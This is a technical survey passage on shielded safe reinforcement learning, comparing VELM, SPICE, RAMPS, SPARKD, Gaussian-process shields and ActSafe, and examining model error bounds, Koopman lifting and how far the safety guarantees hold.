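The grammar has no maximum, minimum, absolute value or if-then rule, so all its formulas are smooth wherever they don't divide by zero. Such a formula cannot be flat on one side of a point and sloped on the other, so VELM cannot represent a speed governor exactly. MARS can represent one with a single hinge. A long ratio of polynomials could come close, but a search that favours short formulas is unlikely to find it.

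The wall in mountain car is harder. Like a spline, any continuous formula must be wrong by up to 0.035 where the velocity jumps to zero. If the data include hard collisions, the largest residual is at least about that size, and VELM uses it as the error bound ε everywhere. The error band for velocity then covers half of the velocity range, so the shield probably couldn't verify anything. If the data contain no collisions, ε stays small and the band is too narrow at the wall.

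Adding a maximum to the grammar would let the search find such kinks, but the verifier would then have to handle dynamics that change inside a reachable set. Wang and Zhu took six of their ten tasks from SPICE's collection but left out mountain-car, and they don't mention clipping or contact in any of their task descriptions. Their results therefore provide little evidence about this problem.

### The largest residual and unvisited states

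Wang and Zhu assume that with enough data, the band is right at every state and action with high probability. More data from the same region does not justify this assumption. If the data covered only small tilts and turning speeds up to 1 radian per second, the term missing from the cart-pole formula would add at most about 0.0002 to the residuals. The resulting ε would not reflect the error of 0.02 at a larger tilt and 5 radians per second.

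Even in the region the data covers, the largest residual is an optimistic estimate of the formula's error, because the search chose the formula to make those residuals small. Errors on new transitions tend to be somewhat larger. Separate test data would remove this bias, but it would not measure the error in unvisited states.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the starting states from which a policy fails can be very rare. The paper verifies decision-tree policies using known dynamics instead of a learned model. One cart-pole policy had a nearly perfect average return but failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a state. Taking the maximum residual over sampled transitions can likewise miss a rare large one.

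VELM's assumption is stronger than its proof requires. As long as the band holds, the shielded agent stays inside the verified sets, so the band only has to be right there. But VELM calculates these sets from the formula, and they can include states the agent has never visited. Checking which parts of each verified set lie far from any recorded transition would show where the proof relies on extrapolation.

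VELM also checks its band during training and searches for a new formula only when a real next state falls outside the band. Searching only then saves time. The check reveals errors at the states the agent visits, but only after the band has failed there.

### Results on ten tasks

Wang and Zhu compared VELM with SPICE, soft actor-critic (SAC) and MBPPO-Lagrangian, using five random seeds. SAC is a standard learning algorithm and did not account for the constraints. MBPPO-Lagrangian learns a neural dynamics model and penalises violations, but has no shield. They left out CRABS, another shielding method, because it completed only about ten episodes a day.

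VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE overall. It was also safer than MBPPO-Lagrangian on every task, and on nine of the ten its reward was about as high as SAC's. Its shield intervened less often than SPICE's on every task except pendulum:

| Task | Steps with intervention, VELM | Steps with intervention, SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| ACC | 23% | 78% |
| Obstacle | 11% | 70% |
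| Obstacle2 | 26% | 34% |
| Road2D | 3% | 18% |
| CarRacing | 17% | 44% |
| CartPole | 12% | 81% |
| CartPoleMove | 16% | 55% |
| CartPoleSwing | 1% | 78% |
| LALO20 | 49% | 79% |

A shield that intervenes more often is not necessarily safer. On CartPole, SPICE overrode the policy at 81% of steps and VELM at 12%, but SPICE had many more safety violations.

Learning the formula took 9% of VELM's running time on average, and building the shield took 28%. Learning the formula took 490 seconds on ACC and at most 48 seconds on any other task. One possible reason is that the leading car in ACC accelerates at random, so new transitions may fall outside the band more often and trigger new searches. *Learning to Undo* (2025) says that methods like VELM may be less applicable in highly random or large environments, where symbolic regression is harder.

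### Rewards near the safety limit

Two tasks reward the agent for approaching the safety limit. In CartPoleMove, the cart must stay within 0.9 of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians of upright, and the reward is x², where x is the cart's distance from the centre. Stopping at 0.8 instead of 0.9 reduces the reward for that step by 21%. In CartPoleSwing, the pole may tilt by up to 1.5 radians, or 86°, and the reward is θ², where θ is the tilt. The best policy swings the pole back and forth almost to the horizontal without letting it fall.

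On both tasks, VELM had almost no violations after the first round. This is good evidence that it can work close to a safety limit, but weaker evidence that its formulas extrapolate. In CartPoleMove, the cart's position has no effect on how the cart or pole accelerates, so a model learned near the centre is equally valid at 0.9. CartPoleSwing is a harder test because gravity acts differently at large tilts, but the first policy was random and had no shield, so the pole may have fallen far enough to supply data at those tilts.

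LALO20, a model of a molecular network with seven state variables, starts close to the unsafe region, so VELM has data near the safety limit from the beginning. VELM had almost no violations but intervened at 49% of steps, and this was the only task on which its reward was clearly below SAC's. SPICE also had almost no violations, but it intervened at 79% of steps and its reward was lower.

### Linearisation or a poor model

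Wang and Zhu attribute SPICE's violations mainly to its linear approximation. They describe its dynamics model as a neural network, but Anderson and colleagues name py-earth, which fits MARS splines. If Wang and Zhu ran SPICE's code unchanged, they compared symbolic formulas with splines.

The linear approximation probably doesn't explain the result on CartPole. A pole near upright behaves almost linearly, and SPICE's horizon is only a tenth of a second. If the pole tilts from 0.10 to 0.15 radians in that time, linearising the true effect of gravity causes an error of about 0.14% of that effect, and the effect of the force on the pole changes by less than 1%. A poor fit, a large ε or a shield with no feasible plan would explain the 81% better. The linear approximation could matter more on CartPoleSwing, where the angles are much larger.

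The experiments cannot separate these causes, because VELM differs from SPICE in its model, its error band, its horizon and its backup controller. Running VELM's shield with a spline, or SPICE's shield with VELM's formula, would show how much of the improvement comes from the formula.

### Verified policies on neural models

Later systems verify policies on neural dynamics models, which do not depend on a grammar. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train a policy to be safe for one step, then two, and so on. If one policy cannot cover all starting states, they train more for the remaining regions. They verified safety for 80 steps of lane following, 50 steps of obstacle avoidance with a car or a simple drone model, and 15 steps with a full drone model. The best competing method reached 4 to 14 steps, depending on the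 task. In lane following, the longer guarantee reduced the average reward to 214, compared with 383 for the best competitor.

Wu and colleagues treat the neural network as the true system, so their proofs don't account for model error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) does account for it. Its system, ReCORS, puts bands with statistical coverage around a neural model's predictions and trains the policy to stay safe within them for as many steps as possible. In seven settings, including cart-pole and drone control, ReCORS achieved the strongest provable guarantees of the methods compared and kept a high average reward.

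*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a program that does the calculation fast enough to use while a robot is moving. For neural dynamics models, the program was about 100 times faster than an established method, and its reachable sets were only slightly larger. A robot arm used it to push a T-shaped object while replanning about ten times a second. In simulations with large disturbances, planning with these sets succeeded more often than ordinary planning.

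Their guarantees also hold only for the learned dynamics, and they suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model's error. Shen and Chou penalise large reachable sets when they train the model, which reduced its accuracy only slightly on average. But a model that smooths over a sudden change also produces smaller sets, so the penalty could hide an error at a point of contact. Shen and Chou name contact-rich dynamics as a remaining difficulty for their method.

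## RAMPS and SPARKD: one linear model for the whole state space

RAMPS and SPARKD, two shields from 2026, use a single linear dynamics model for all states. SPICE also plans with a linear model, but it derives a new one from its spline at every time step. A single linear model has no knots, so it can't have an overfitted hinge at the edge of the data, and the shield can use the learned model itself. But the same coefficients have to fit the whole state space, including the edges.

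*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) presents RAMPS. The same four researchers developed SPARKD, and one of them, Greg Anderson, led the work on SPICE. On simulated legged robots, where SPICE failed to train, both RAMPS and SPARKD usually had far fewer violations than the other methods. The experiments suggest that allowing for model error contributed at least as much to this as the model's accuracy.

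### Lifting

Lifting means adding functions of the state as extra variables, called features, so that a linear model can describe nonlinear dynamics. Take a system with two state variables and an action a:

x′ = 0.9x
y′ = 0.5y + x² + a

The x² makes the second equation nonlinear. Now add the feature w = x². Its next value is (0.9x)² = 0.81w, so the three variables together follow linear equations:

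x′ = 0.9x
y′ = 0.5y + w + a
w′ = 0.81w

These equations are exact for any number of steps. They have the form z′ = Az + Ba, where z is the lifted state (x, y, w).

Few nonlinear systems become exactly linear with a finite number of features. If drag slows a car according to x′ = x − 0.1x², the next value of x² is x² − 0.2x³ + 0.01x⁴. The model then needs x³ and x⁴ as features too, and their next values contain still higher powers. The theory behind lifting uses the Koopman operator, which turns any function of the state into the function that gives its value one step later. This operator is linear even for nonlinear dynamics, but it generally acts on infinitely many functions. A practical model uses only a finite number of features, so it usually has some error.

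In SPARKD, a neural network learns the features together with A and B. Training minimises the prediction error over several steps and gives later steps less weight. The lifted state also contains the original state variables, so a speed limit remains a linear constraint. RAMPS has two versions. RAMPS + L fits an ordinary linear regression in the original state, and RAMPS + K uses a lifted state.

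### Actions in a lifted model

In the example, the action changes only y. If it also changed x, so that x′ = 0.9x + a, the next value of w would be 0.81w + 1.8xa + a². The last two terms do not fit the form Ba, which both shields require.

*Extracting Koopman Operators for Prediction and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (Uchida and Duraisamy, 2023) shows that this problem is common. One example is the system x′ = sin x + a with the features x and sin x. The lifted model can predict the next state perfectly, but starting from x = 0 its error in the sine feature is |sin a|. For a = π/2, the model correctly predicts x = π/2 but leaves the sine feature at 0 instead of 1, so its prediction of the state at the second step is off by 1. A one-step test of the state would not reveal this error, but a shield that plans five steps ahead relies on the later predictions too.

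Ambadkar and colleagues support SPARKD's assumption about model error with a theorem that a lifted model converges to the Koopman operator as the number of features grows. The theorem describes a system without actions. Uchida and Duraisamy point out that convergence no longer holds for the standard fitting method when the system has actions, so more features and more data may not improve the model. Even without actions, convergence in the limit does not bound the error of a model with a given number of features.

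### Checking several steps ahead

In a linear model, the state after j steps is a linear function of the j actions. The shield can therefore compute the constraints for the whole horizon from powers of A and then choose a plan with a quadratic program, as SPICE does. For a constraint p·z ≤ q, let h(z) = q − p·z be the room left before the limit. RAMPS requires, for each step j,

h(zⱼ) ≥ λʲ · h(z₀) + ε · (‖p‖ + ‖pA‖ + … + ‖pA^(j−1)‖)

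Here zⱼ is the predicted state, ε bounds the error of each component of the prediction, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The error term is the same as in SPICE. The term with λ makes h a control barrier function, which restricts how quickly the system may approach the safety limit. With λ close to 0, the condition reduces to SPICE's.

Suppose the car from the speed-limit example travels at 0.9, with a limit of 1 and ε = 0.01. A one-step check with λ near 0 permits accelerations up to 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the next predicted speed must be at least 0.05 + 0.01 below the limit, so the acceleration can be at most 0.4. With λ = 0.9, the car cannot accelerate. A larger λ keeps the car further from the limit, but it also reduces reward and can leave the quadratic program without a solution. In Ambadkar and colleagues' experiments, an overly strict λ harmed both safety and reward.

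RAMPS also adapts its horizon, searching for the longest one, up to five steps, that has a solution. The minimum is the number of steps an action needs to affect the constrained variable. For a limit on a pendulum's angle, this is two, because torque changes the angular velocity first and the angle one step later. For a car at 0.96 whose brakes remove only 0.02 per step, with ε = 0.034, a five-step plan fails the check even under full braking, but a two-step plan passes if λ is close to 0. The shorter plan keeps the shield working, but it doesn't show whether the third step will be safe.

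If no horizon works, a backup policy takes over. This happened in less than 2% of time steps on the legged robots and never on the pendulum or the humanoid. But the safety theorem requires a solution at every step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a rate of 2% would leave 20 steps that the theorem does not cover.

### The error bound in RAMPS

RAMPS estimates ε from the one-step errors on held-out transitions, and updates both the model and ε as new data arrive. Ambadkar and colleagues describe ε as the largest of these errors, but they found that a bound at the 99th percentile was necessary for high safety and reward. Removing the error term led to continuous violations, regardless of the other settings.

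Their second theorem bounds the probability that a new error exceeds ε. If ε is the q-quantile of N independent errors, this probability is at most

δ = 1 − q + 1/(2N)^(1/3) + 1/(4 · 2^(1/3) · N^(2/3))

With 10,000 errors and q = 0.99, δ is about 0.047. The probability of staying safe for K steps is at least 1 − Kδ, which is 76% for five steps but guarantees nothing from 22 steps on. Guaranteeing 95% safety over 1,000 steps with this bound would require more than four trillion held-out errors. The bound is loose, so the actual probability of staying safe may be much higher. It could also be lower, because the theorem assumes that new errors come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and a changing policy alters that distribution.

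### Slack in SPARKD

SPARKD applies SPICE's weakest-precondition calculation to the lifted model and adds slack variables. A slack variable sᵢ is the amount by which a plan may break the constraint on the state that follows action i. The quadratic program minimises

|a₀ − proposal|² + 10⁶ · (s₀ + s₁ + … + s₄)

Suppose the car with weak brakes travels at 0.97. Under full braking, its worst-case speeds over the next five steps are 0.984, 0.998, 1.012, 1.026 and 1.040. SPICE would find no valid plan and switch to its backup controller. SPARKD brakes fully and uses slack of 0.012, 0.026 and 0.040 in the last three steps. Since s₀ is zero, the next speed is safe if the model's error stays within ε.

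*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) proves for a similar shield that a linear penalty with a large enough weight leaves all slack at zero whenever a plan without slack exists. A squared penalty does not guarantee this. For example, if the policy proposes a = 1, the limit is a ≤ 0.9 and the weight is 10, a squared penalty leads to a slack of 0.009, whereas a linear penalty leads to none.

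A zero s₀ guarantees only that the next state is safe, with probability at least 1 − δ. When the constraint limits position, s₀ can be zero even if a collision is already unavoidable. The robot in the SPICE section that was 0.35 from a wall at speed 1 could no longer stop in time, but its next position was safe whatever it did, so s₀ would be zero. The later slack variables would show the coming collision but not prevent it. If the car with weak brakes travels at 0.99, even s₀ has to be positive. SPARKD's algorithm requires s₀ = 0 and does not specify what to do in this case.

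### Results

Ambadkar and colleagues compared both shields with SPICE and with three algorithms, SauteRL, CUP and P3O, that have no shield and treat safety as a limit on accumulated penalties. In the SPARKD experiments, a violation ended the episode and brought a penalty of 100 for every method. Training lasted 500,000 steps on both legged robots and 200,000 on the other tasks. The table shows the average number of violations during training.

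| Task | State variables | Best method without shield | SPICE | SPARKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acc | 2 | 92 | 74 | 14 |
| pendulum | 3 | 91 | 494 | 87 |
| car-racing | 4 | 66 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SafeHopper | 11 | 620 | failed | 161 |
| SafeCheetah | 17 | 271 | failed | 96 |

SPARKD had the fewest violations on four of the five tasks, though its lead on pendulum is within the variation between runs. SPICE had none on car-racing, which contradicts the claim in the paper's text that SPARKD had the fewest on all five. SPARKD's return was competitive on pendulum and the two legged robots, but lower than that of less safe methods on acc and car-racing. Car-racing gives a negative reward at every step until the finish, so methods that crash early can receive a higher return.

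RAMPS used similar tasks, plus a four-legged robot and a humanoid with 348 state variables and 17 action variables. L again stands for a linear model in the original state, and K for a Koopman model. The RAMPS columns use PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

| Task | Best method without shield | SPICE + L | SPICE + K | RAMPS + L | RAMPS + K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 91 | 495 | 87 | 69 | 53 |
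| SafeHopper | 620 | failed | 459 | 193 | 172 |
| SafeCheetah | 122 | failed | 169 | 7 | 26 |
| SafeAnt | 1,221 | failed | failed | 162 | 111 |
| SafeHumanoid | 172 | failed | failed | 137 | 154 |

On the humanoid, RAMPS was only slightly better than the best method without a shield, and the difference is within the variation between runs. With SAC in place of PPO, RAMPS + K had only 11 violations there, so the choice of learning algorithm had a large effect. In a harder version with limits on 21 velocities at once, RAMPS had 256 violations and a return of about 5,000, while the methods without a shield had more than 3,000 violations and returns of about 500. Several shielding methods, including VELM, did not train stably on the legged robots. RAMPS's shield takes 0.23 to 0.40 milliseconds per step on the tasks from pendulum to ant.

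The plain linear model was less accurate than the Koopman model on SafeCheetah but had fewer violations. Ambadkar and colleagues explain that its larger errors increased ε, which widened the shield's safety margin. The agent also earned less reward.

### The comparison with SPICE

In the RAMPS paper, Ambadkar and colleagues describe SPICE's model as "a simple linear model" that failed to scale to SafeHopper and SafeCheetah, and in the SPARKD paper they write that it "fails entirely" on these tasks. In the tables, a failure means that training stopped or that the agent never completed a safe episode, so there are no violation counts for these runs. Neither the SPARKD paper nor the main text of the RAMPS paper mentions splines or poor fits near the observation bounds, and neither paper reports measuring where in the state space SPICE's model was wrong.

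*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026), a short conference version, calls SPICE's model "piecewise linear", which is consistent with a MARS spline without product terms. It says that SPICE + K uses SPICE's shield with a Koopman model to allow a fair comparison. On Pendulum, replacing SPICE's model with the Koopman model reduced violations from 495 to 87, which is good evidence that the original model caused many of them. The Koopman model removes both the spline's errors and the error of linearising it, so the result does not show which mattered more, or whether the errors occurred near an edge.

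SPICE + K and RAMPS + K both use Koopman models, but RAMPS had fewer violations. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to RAMPS explicitly allowing for model error. SPICE's constraint contains the same error term, so the advantage more likely comes from the value of ε, the term with λ, the adaptive horizon or the learning algorithm.

### A linear model at the edges

A single line varies less at the edge of the data than a spline with many knots, but it is biased where the true function is curved. Gravity pulls on a pendulum in proportion to sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright. If a linear model uses θ as its input and the data cover the full circle evenly, the best slope is about 0.30:

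| Angle θ | True value, sin θ | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π/2 | 1 | 0.48 |
| π | 0 | 0.95 |

The largest errors are at the two ends of the range. If ε were the 99th percentile of the errors, the 1% of states it left out would all lie within about 0.03 radians of an end. If ε were the maximum, the shield would have to allow at every angle for an error nearly as large as gravity's strongest pull. With data only between −0.4 and 0.4 radians, which is the safe range in SPARKD's pendulum task, the error at the ends is 0.004. The task may not have this problem anyway, because two of its three state variables are normally the sine and cosine of the angle.

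Lifting can reduce this bias, but some features grow quickly outside the range of the data. An error of 0.01 in the coefficient of x² changes the prediction by 0.01 at x = 1 and by 0.25 at x = 5. *Control-aware Learning of Koopman Embedding Models* (2022) compares two lifted models of the system x′ = x²e^(−x) + a, whose nonlinear term is about 0.5 at x = 2 and about 30 at x = −2. Both models predict the next state perfectly, but the one with more features predicts its lifted state very inaccurately for negative x, and a controller based on it makes the system oscillate.

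Ambadkar and colleagues mention bounding SPARKD's learned features but do not describe how. They report the model's R², the share of variance it explains, which is 0.98 for one step on SafeHopper and 0.81 for five steps, the horizon of the shield. Both figures are averages. *Learning Stable Koopman Embeddings for Identification and Control* (2024) bounds the error of a lifted model for a class of stable systems by

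C · ε_max / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is a number below 1 that describes how fast the model's state decays, C is a constant, and ε_max is the largest error of the lifting within a bounded region. One badly fitted edge of the region is enough to make the whole bound large.

### Errors under a new policy

Kushwaha and Biron measured how often a Koopman model's error stayed within a margin. They set the margin to cover 95% of the errors on held-out data from the policy that had collected the training data. When they trained new policies behind the shield, coverage fell as low as 3% on simulated quadrotors and 0.2% on HalfCheetah, a legged robot.

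This happened because the policy that collected the data added only a little noise to its actions, so about 97% of their variation depended on the state. The regression could not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state in which the policy usually took it. For one of a quadrotor's four motors, the model even got the sign of the effect wrong. The agent could therefore leave the data by taking a different action in a familiar state.

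Noisier actions during data collection raised the median coverage on the quadrotors to between 88% and 96%. Keeping the old model and recalculating only the margin made the margin 5 to 13 times as large. RAMPS also refits its model, which should help if the actions in the new data vary enough. On the legged robots, coverage stayed at 53% to 64% even with noisier actions. Kushwaha and Biron take this as a sign that the features did not capture contact with the ground.

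Low coverage did not always cause violations, because an error beyond the margin matters only when the plan has little room left. Plans had little room left in at most 3% of steps on the quadrotors, but in 69% on Walker, another legged robot, and 99% on HalfCheetah, where the reward favours running at the speed limit. Replacing the margin that adapted to recent errors during training with a fixed one raised the share of steps with a violation from 2.4% to 31.9% on Walker and from 0% to 72.3% on HalfCheetah.

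Kushwaha and Biron also tested whether the learned model caused the failures they saw when they changed a quadrotor's weight or delayed the actions in cart-pole. They replaced the learned model with a physical one whose one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. Most results hardly changed. With delayed actions, cart-pole still broke a constraint in at least 93% of episodes. A quadrotor that was 5% heavier than expected still broke its altitude limit in every episode on the three-dimensional tasks, because its motors had too little thrust in reserve. The one clear exception was a lighter quadrotor, whose share of unsafe episodes fell from 26% to 4%.

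RAMPS and SPARKD, like SPICE, use one ε for all states and actions. The earlier *Robust Model Predictive Control with Data-Driven Koopman Operators* (Mamakoukas, Di Cairano and Vinod, 2022) avoids this by using the training errors to estimate how quickly the model's error can change with the state and action. If the error is 0.01 at a training example and can grow by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, it is at most 0.03 at a distance of 0.1 from that example. This bound is tight near the training data and widens farther away, but it can be too small if the error changes faster outside the data than within them.

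## Gaussian process models and error bars that widen away from the data

Mamakoukas and colleagues calculate their widening error bound separately from the model, whereas a Gaussian process gives an error bar with every prediction, narrow near the training data and wide far from them. A shield can use these error bars to permit actions that the data support and block those that lead too far beyond the data. Whether the bars are wide enough depends on an assumption about how smooth the true dynamics are.

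### From a kernel to an error bar

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The user chooses a prior mean, often zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also known as the squared exponential or RBF kernel:

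k(x, x′) = α² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here α is the prior standard deviation, the uncertainty before any data arrive. The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function's values stay similar. In a dynamics model, x combines the state and the action, and each variable in x has its own length scale. Each state variable has its own Gaussian process.

Suppose there are observations y with noise variance s². With a zero prior mean, the prediction μ and its standard deviation σ are then

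μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where K contains the covariances between the training inputs, k(x) contains those between x and the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The second formula does not contain y. Once the user has fixed the kernel and the noise variance, the error bar depends only on where the data lie.

For a single noise-free observation at distance d and α = 1, the formulas reduce to

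μ = y · exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)) and σ = √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

| Distance from the data | σ for ℓ = 1 | σ for ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If the correct length scale is 1 and the user sets it to 2, the error bar at distance 1 shrinks from 0.80 to 0.47. The prediction also gets worse because it stays too close to y. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.84, and a nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value only 73% of the time.

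Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior mean. Goodall's models predict the change in the state with a prior mean of zero, so they predict that the state stays the same there, whereas a spline would continue at its last slope. The error bar levels off at α, so if the true function differs from the prior mean by many times α, the interval does not contain it, however far the input is from the data.

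### The regularity assumption behind β

Safe learning methods use the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x). For a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process, β = 2 gives about 95% coverage at any single input, but a safety proof needs the interval to hold at all inputs and training rounds at once. The proof must also apply to the real dynamics, which are one fixed function rather than a random draw.

Most proofs therefore assume that this function belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains finite weighted sums of kernel functions, Σ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and their limits. These proofs also assume an upper bound B on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness. For a finite sum, the squared norm is Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

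With α = ℓ = 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. A function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 1 has a norm of at least 2.3, and the same fall over a distance of 0.1 requires a norm of at least 20.

If the data have no noise, the prediction error is at most B·σ(x) everywhere. Noise requires a larger factor. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

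β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(m/δ)))

where m is the number of state variables and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The information gain γ is the most that a given number of observations could reduce the uncertainty, so it grows as data accumulate. For B = 2, γ = 10, m = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is about 7.5.

*Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) avoids the need for a bound on the true function's norm by assuming that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. It bounds the error on a grid of inputs, then uses Lipschitz constants to extend the bound to the points between them.

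### Safe sets from 2014 to 2018

Akametalu and colleagues combined Gaussian processes with reachability analysis in 2014. A year later, Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, which tunes a setting such as a controller's gain without trying any setting whose performance falls below a threshold. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) describe in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, SafeOpt starts from a few settings known to be safe and computes a lower bound on the performance of each, μ − βσ. If a setting's lower bound is 0.4 above the threshold and performance has a Lipschitz constant of 2, every setting within a distance of 0.2 is also safe. SafeOpt then considers the settings in this enlarged set that might be the best or might enlarge the set further, and tries the one with the widest confidence interval.

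Turchetta and colleagues applied the idea to finite sets of states in 2016, and Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to continuous dynamics in 2017. In 2018, Koller and colleagues used Gaussian process models to plan action sequences that satisfy constraints with high probability.

The proofs require a β that depends on B, but according to Fiedler and colleagues, all the SafeOpt implementations they knew of used a rule of thumb such as β = 2, 3 or 4. They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with norm 10, for which the proofs require a β above 10. They gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel and length scale. The data came from the interval [0, 1], but they checked the error bars over [−2, 2], so most of the test was extrapolation. In 27% of the data sets, the true function went outside the error bars somewhere. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs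 tried an unsafe setting.

Using the proven β requires knowing B, the bound on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that engineers cannot currently derive such a bound from what they usually know about a system. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Overestimating the norm makes exploration overcautious, and underestimating it can make exploration unsafe.

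### Recovery-based shielding

Goodall's shield combines a Gaussian process model with a backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. In the speed-limit task, the backup controller brakes, and the invariant set contains all legal speeds. In cart-pole, it is a region around the upright position. When the policy proposes an action, the shield does the following:

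1. It predicts a normal distribution for the state after the proposed action.
2. It continues the prediction under the backup controller, by default up to step 20. Each step starts from an uncertain state, so the shield computes the mean and covariance of the next state and treats its distribution as normal again.
3. It draws an ellipsoid of 3.82 standard deviations around each predicted mean.
4. It permits the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

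Suppose the model predicts a speed of 0.97 under a limit of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.005, the ellipsoid reaches 0.989 and the action passes the check. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it reaches 1.008 and the shield blocks the action. Because the standard deviation grows away from the data, the shield can block an action there even if it would allow one with the same predicted speed near the data.

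The first theorem assumes that the system starts in the invariant set and that each check is wrong with probability at most ε_t. The whole run is then safe with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the ε_t over all steps. For 200 steps and ε_t = 0.0001, this bound is 98%. The proof is by induction. Whenever the shield rejects an action, the previous check has already shown that the backup controller can return the system to the invariant set. SPICE has no such fallback when its constraints have no solution.

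A second theorem connects the checks to the learned model. It requires Lipschitz continuous dynamics, error bars that are correctly calibrated along the predicted trajectory, and state distributions that are close to normal. The theorem includes a factor β, but the algorithm omits it and relies on the 3.82 standard deviations, so underestimating σ directly weakens the shield.

The proof also assumes that each ellipsoid contains at least 99.99% of the possible states, but with cart-pole's four state variables, an ellipsoid of this size contains only 99.4% of a normal distribution. This error affects the shield less than the proof, because the probability of crossing any one side of the safe set at a given step is still below 0.01%.

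Goodall drew 5,000 samples per step to test whether the predicted distributions were normal. Most of the reported steps passed on cart-pole and mountain car, but nearly all of the later steps failed on the obstacle tasks. Skewness was small in every case, but a check at the 99.99% level depends on the tails of the distribution, where small departures from normality matter most.

At the end of training, the shielded agent had a safety probability of 1.000 on all ten tasks, after some violations early on. CPO and a method with an adaptive penalty (PPO-Lagrangian) had these results:

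| Task | Return, shield | Return, CPO | Safety, CPO | Return, penalty | Safety, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 1.000 | 188 | 0.910 |
| Cart-pole with a target | 31 | 152 | 0.980 | 171 | 0.811 |
| Mountain car | 91 | −30 | 0.995 | 73 | 0.884 |
| Obstacle2 | 23 | 15 | 0.939 | 34 | 0.000 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,005 | 0.976 | 624 | 0.000 |

In cart-pole with a target, the agent receives a reward only while the cart meets an additional goal, and the shield eliminated most of the agent's return. Even with exact equations and no noise, the returns under two shields were only 43 and 65 on this task. This suggests that much of the loss comes from relying on a backup controller rather than from wide error bars.

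On Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield replaced the learned policy's action at every step. The invariant set was tiny compared with the robot's normal range of movement, so the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable. Under the shield's control, the robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so.

For most tasks, Goodall derived the backup controller and the invariant set from the environment's equations, which an engineer working with an unknown system would not have.

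### ActSafe

ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) checks whole policies instead of single actions. Each time step has a cost, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit. ActSafe begins with a set of policies known to be safe and works in two phases.

In the first phase, it ignores the task's reward and looks for data. It considers all dynamics functions that have stayed within μ ± βσ in every round so far, and calls a policy's cost pessimistic if it is the highest expected cost under any of them. It adds a new policy to the safe set if a policy π′ already in the set satisfies

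(pessimistic cost of π′) + (largest possible difference in cost between the two policies) ≤ limit

From this set of safe policies, ActSafe runs the one that could pass through the most uncertain states. This choice is optimistic because it uses whichever plausible dynamics would lead to the most uncertainty. The new data shrink the error bars, which lowers the pessimistic cost estimates and lets more policies into the set. In the second phase, ActSafe maximises the task's reward within the constraint. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never find the best policy if that policy lay outside the initial safe set.

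The theorem assumes Lipschitz continuous dynamics and costs, normally distributed noise and a bound on the RKHS norm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode. After enough episodes, the final policy is also nearly optimal among those that ActSafe can reach by enlarging the safe set a given number of times. The required number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

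As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two tasks. The pendulum's angular speed had to stay below 6, with a cost limit of zero, and the cart-pole's cart had to stay within 0.5 of the centre, with a cost limit of 0.75. After ten episodes of exploration, they used the learned model to plan a swing-up. ActSafe incurred no costs during learning. A version that planned with the mean prediction alone violated the constraints, and so did OPAX, an exploration method without constraints. ActSafe's pessimism led to a lower final reward than either of the other methods achieved.

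The program used in the experiments differs from the algorithm in the theorem. Finding the worst plausible dynamics is intractable, so the program simulates several trajectories, draws each next state at random from the model's error bars, and takes the highest cost. It also replaces the hard constraint with a large penalty. Errors drawn independently at each step partly cancel, but a wrong model may err in the same direction every time. If each step adds an error of σ and earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, errors in the same direction add up to 25σ after 25 steps, while independent errors typically add up to about 5σ.

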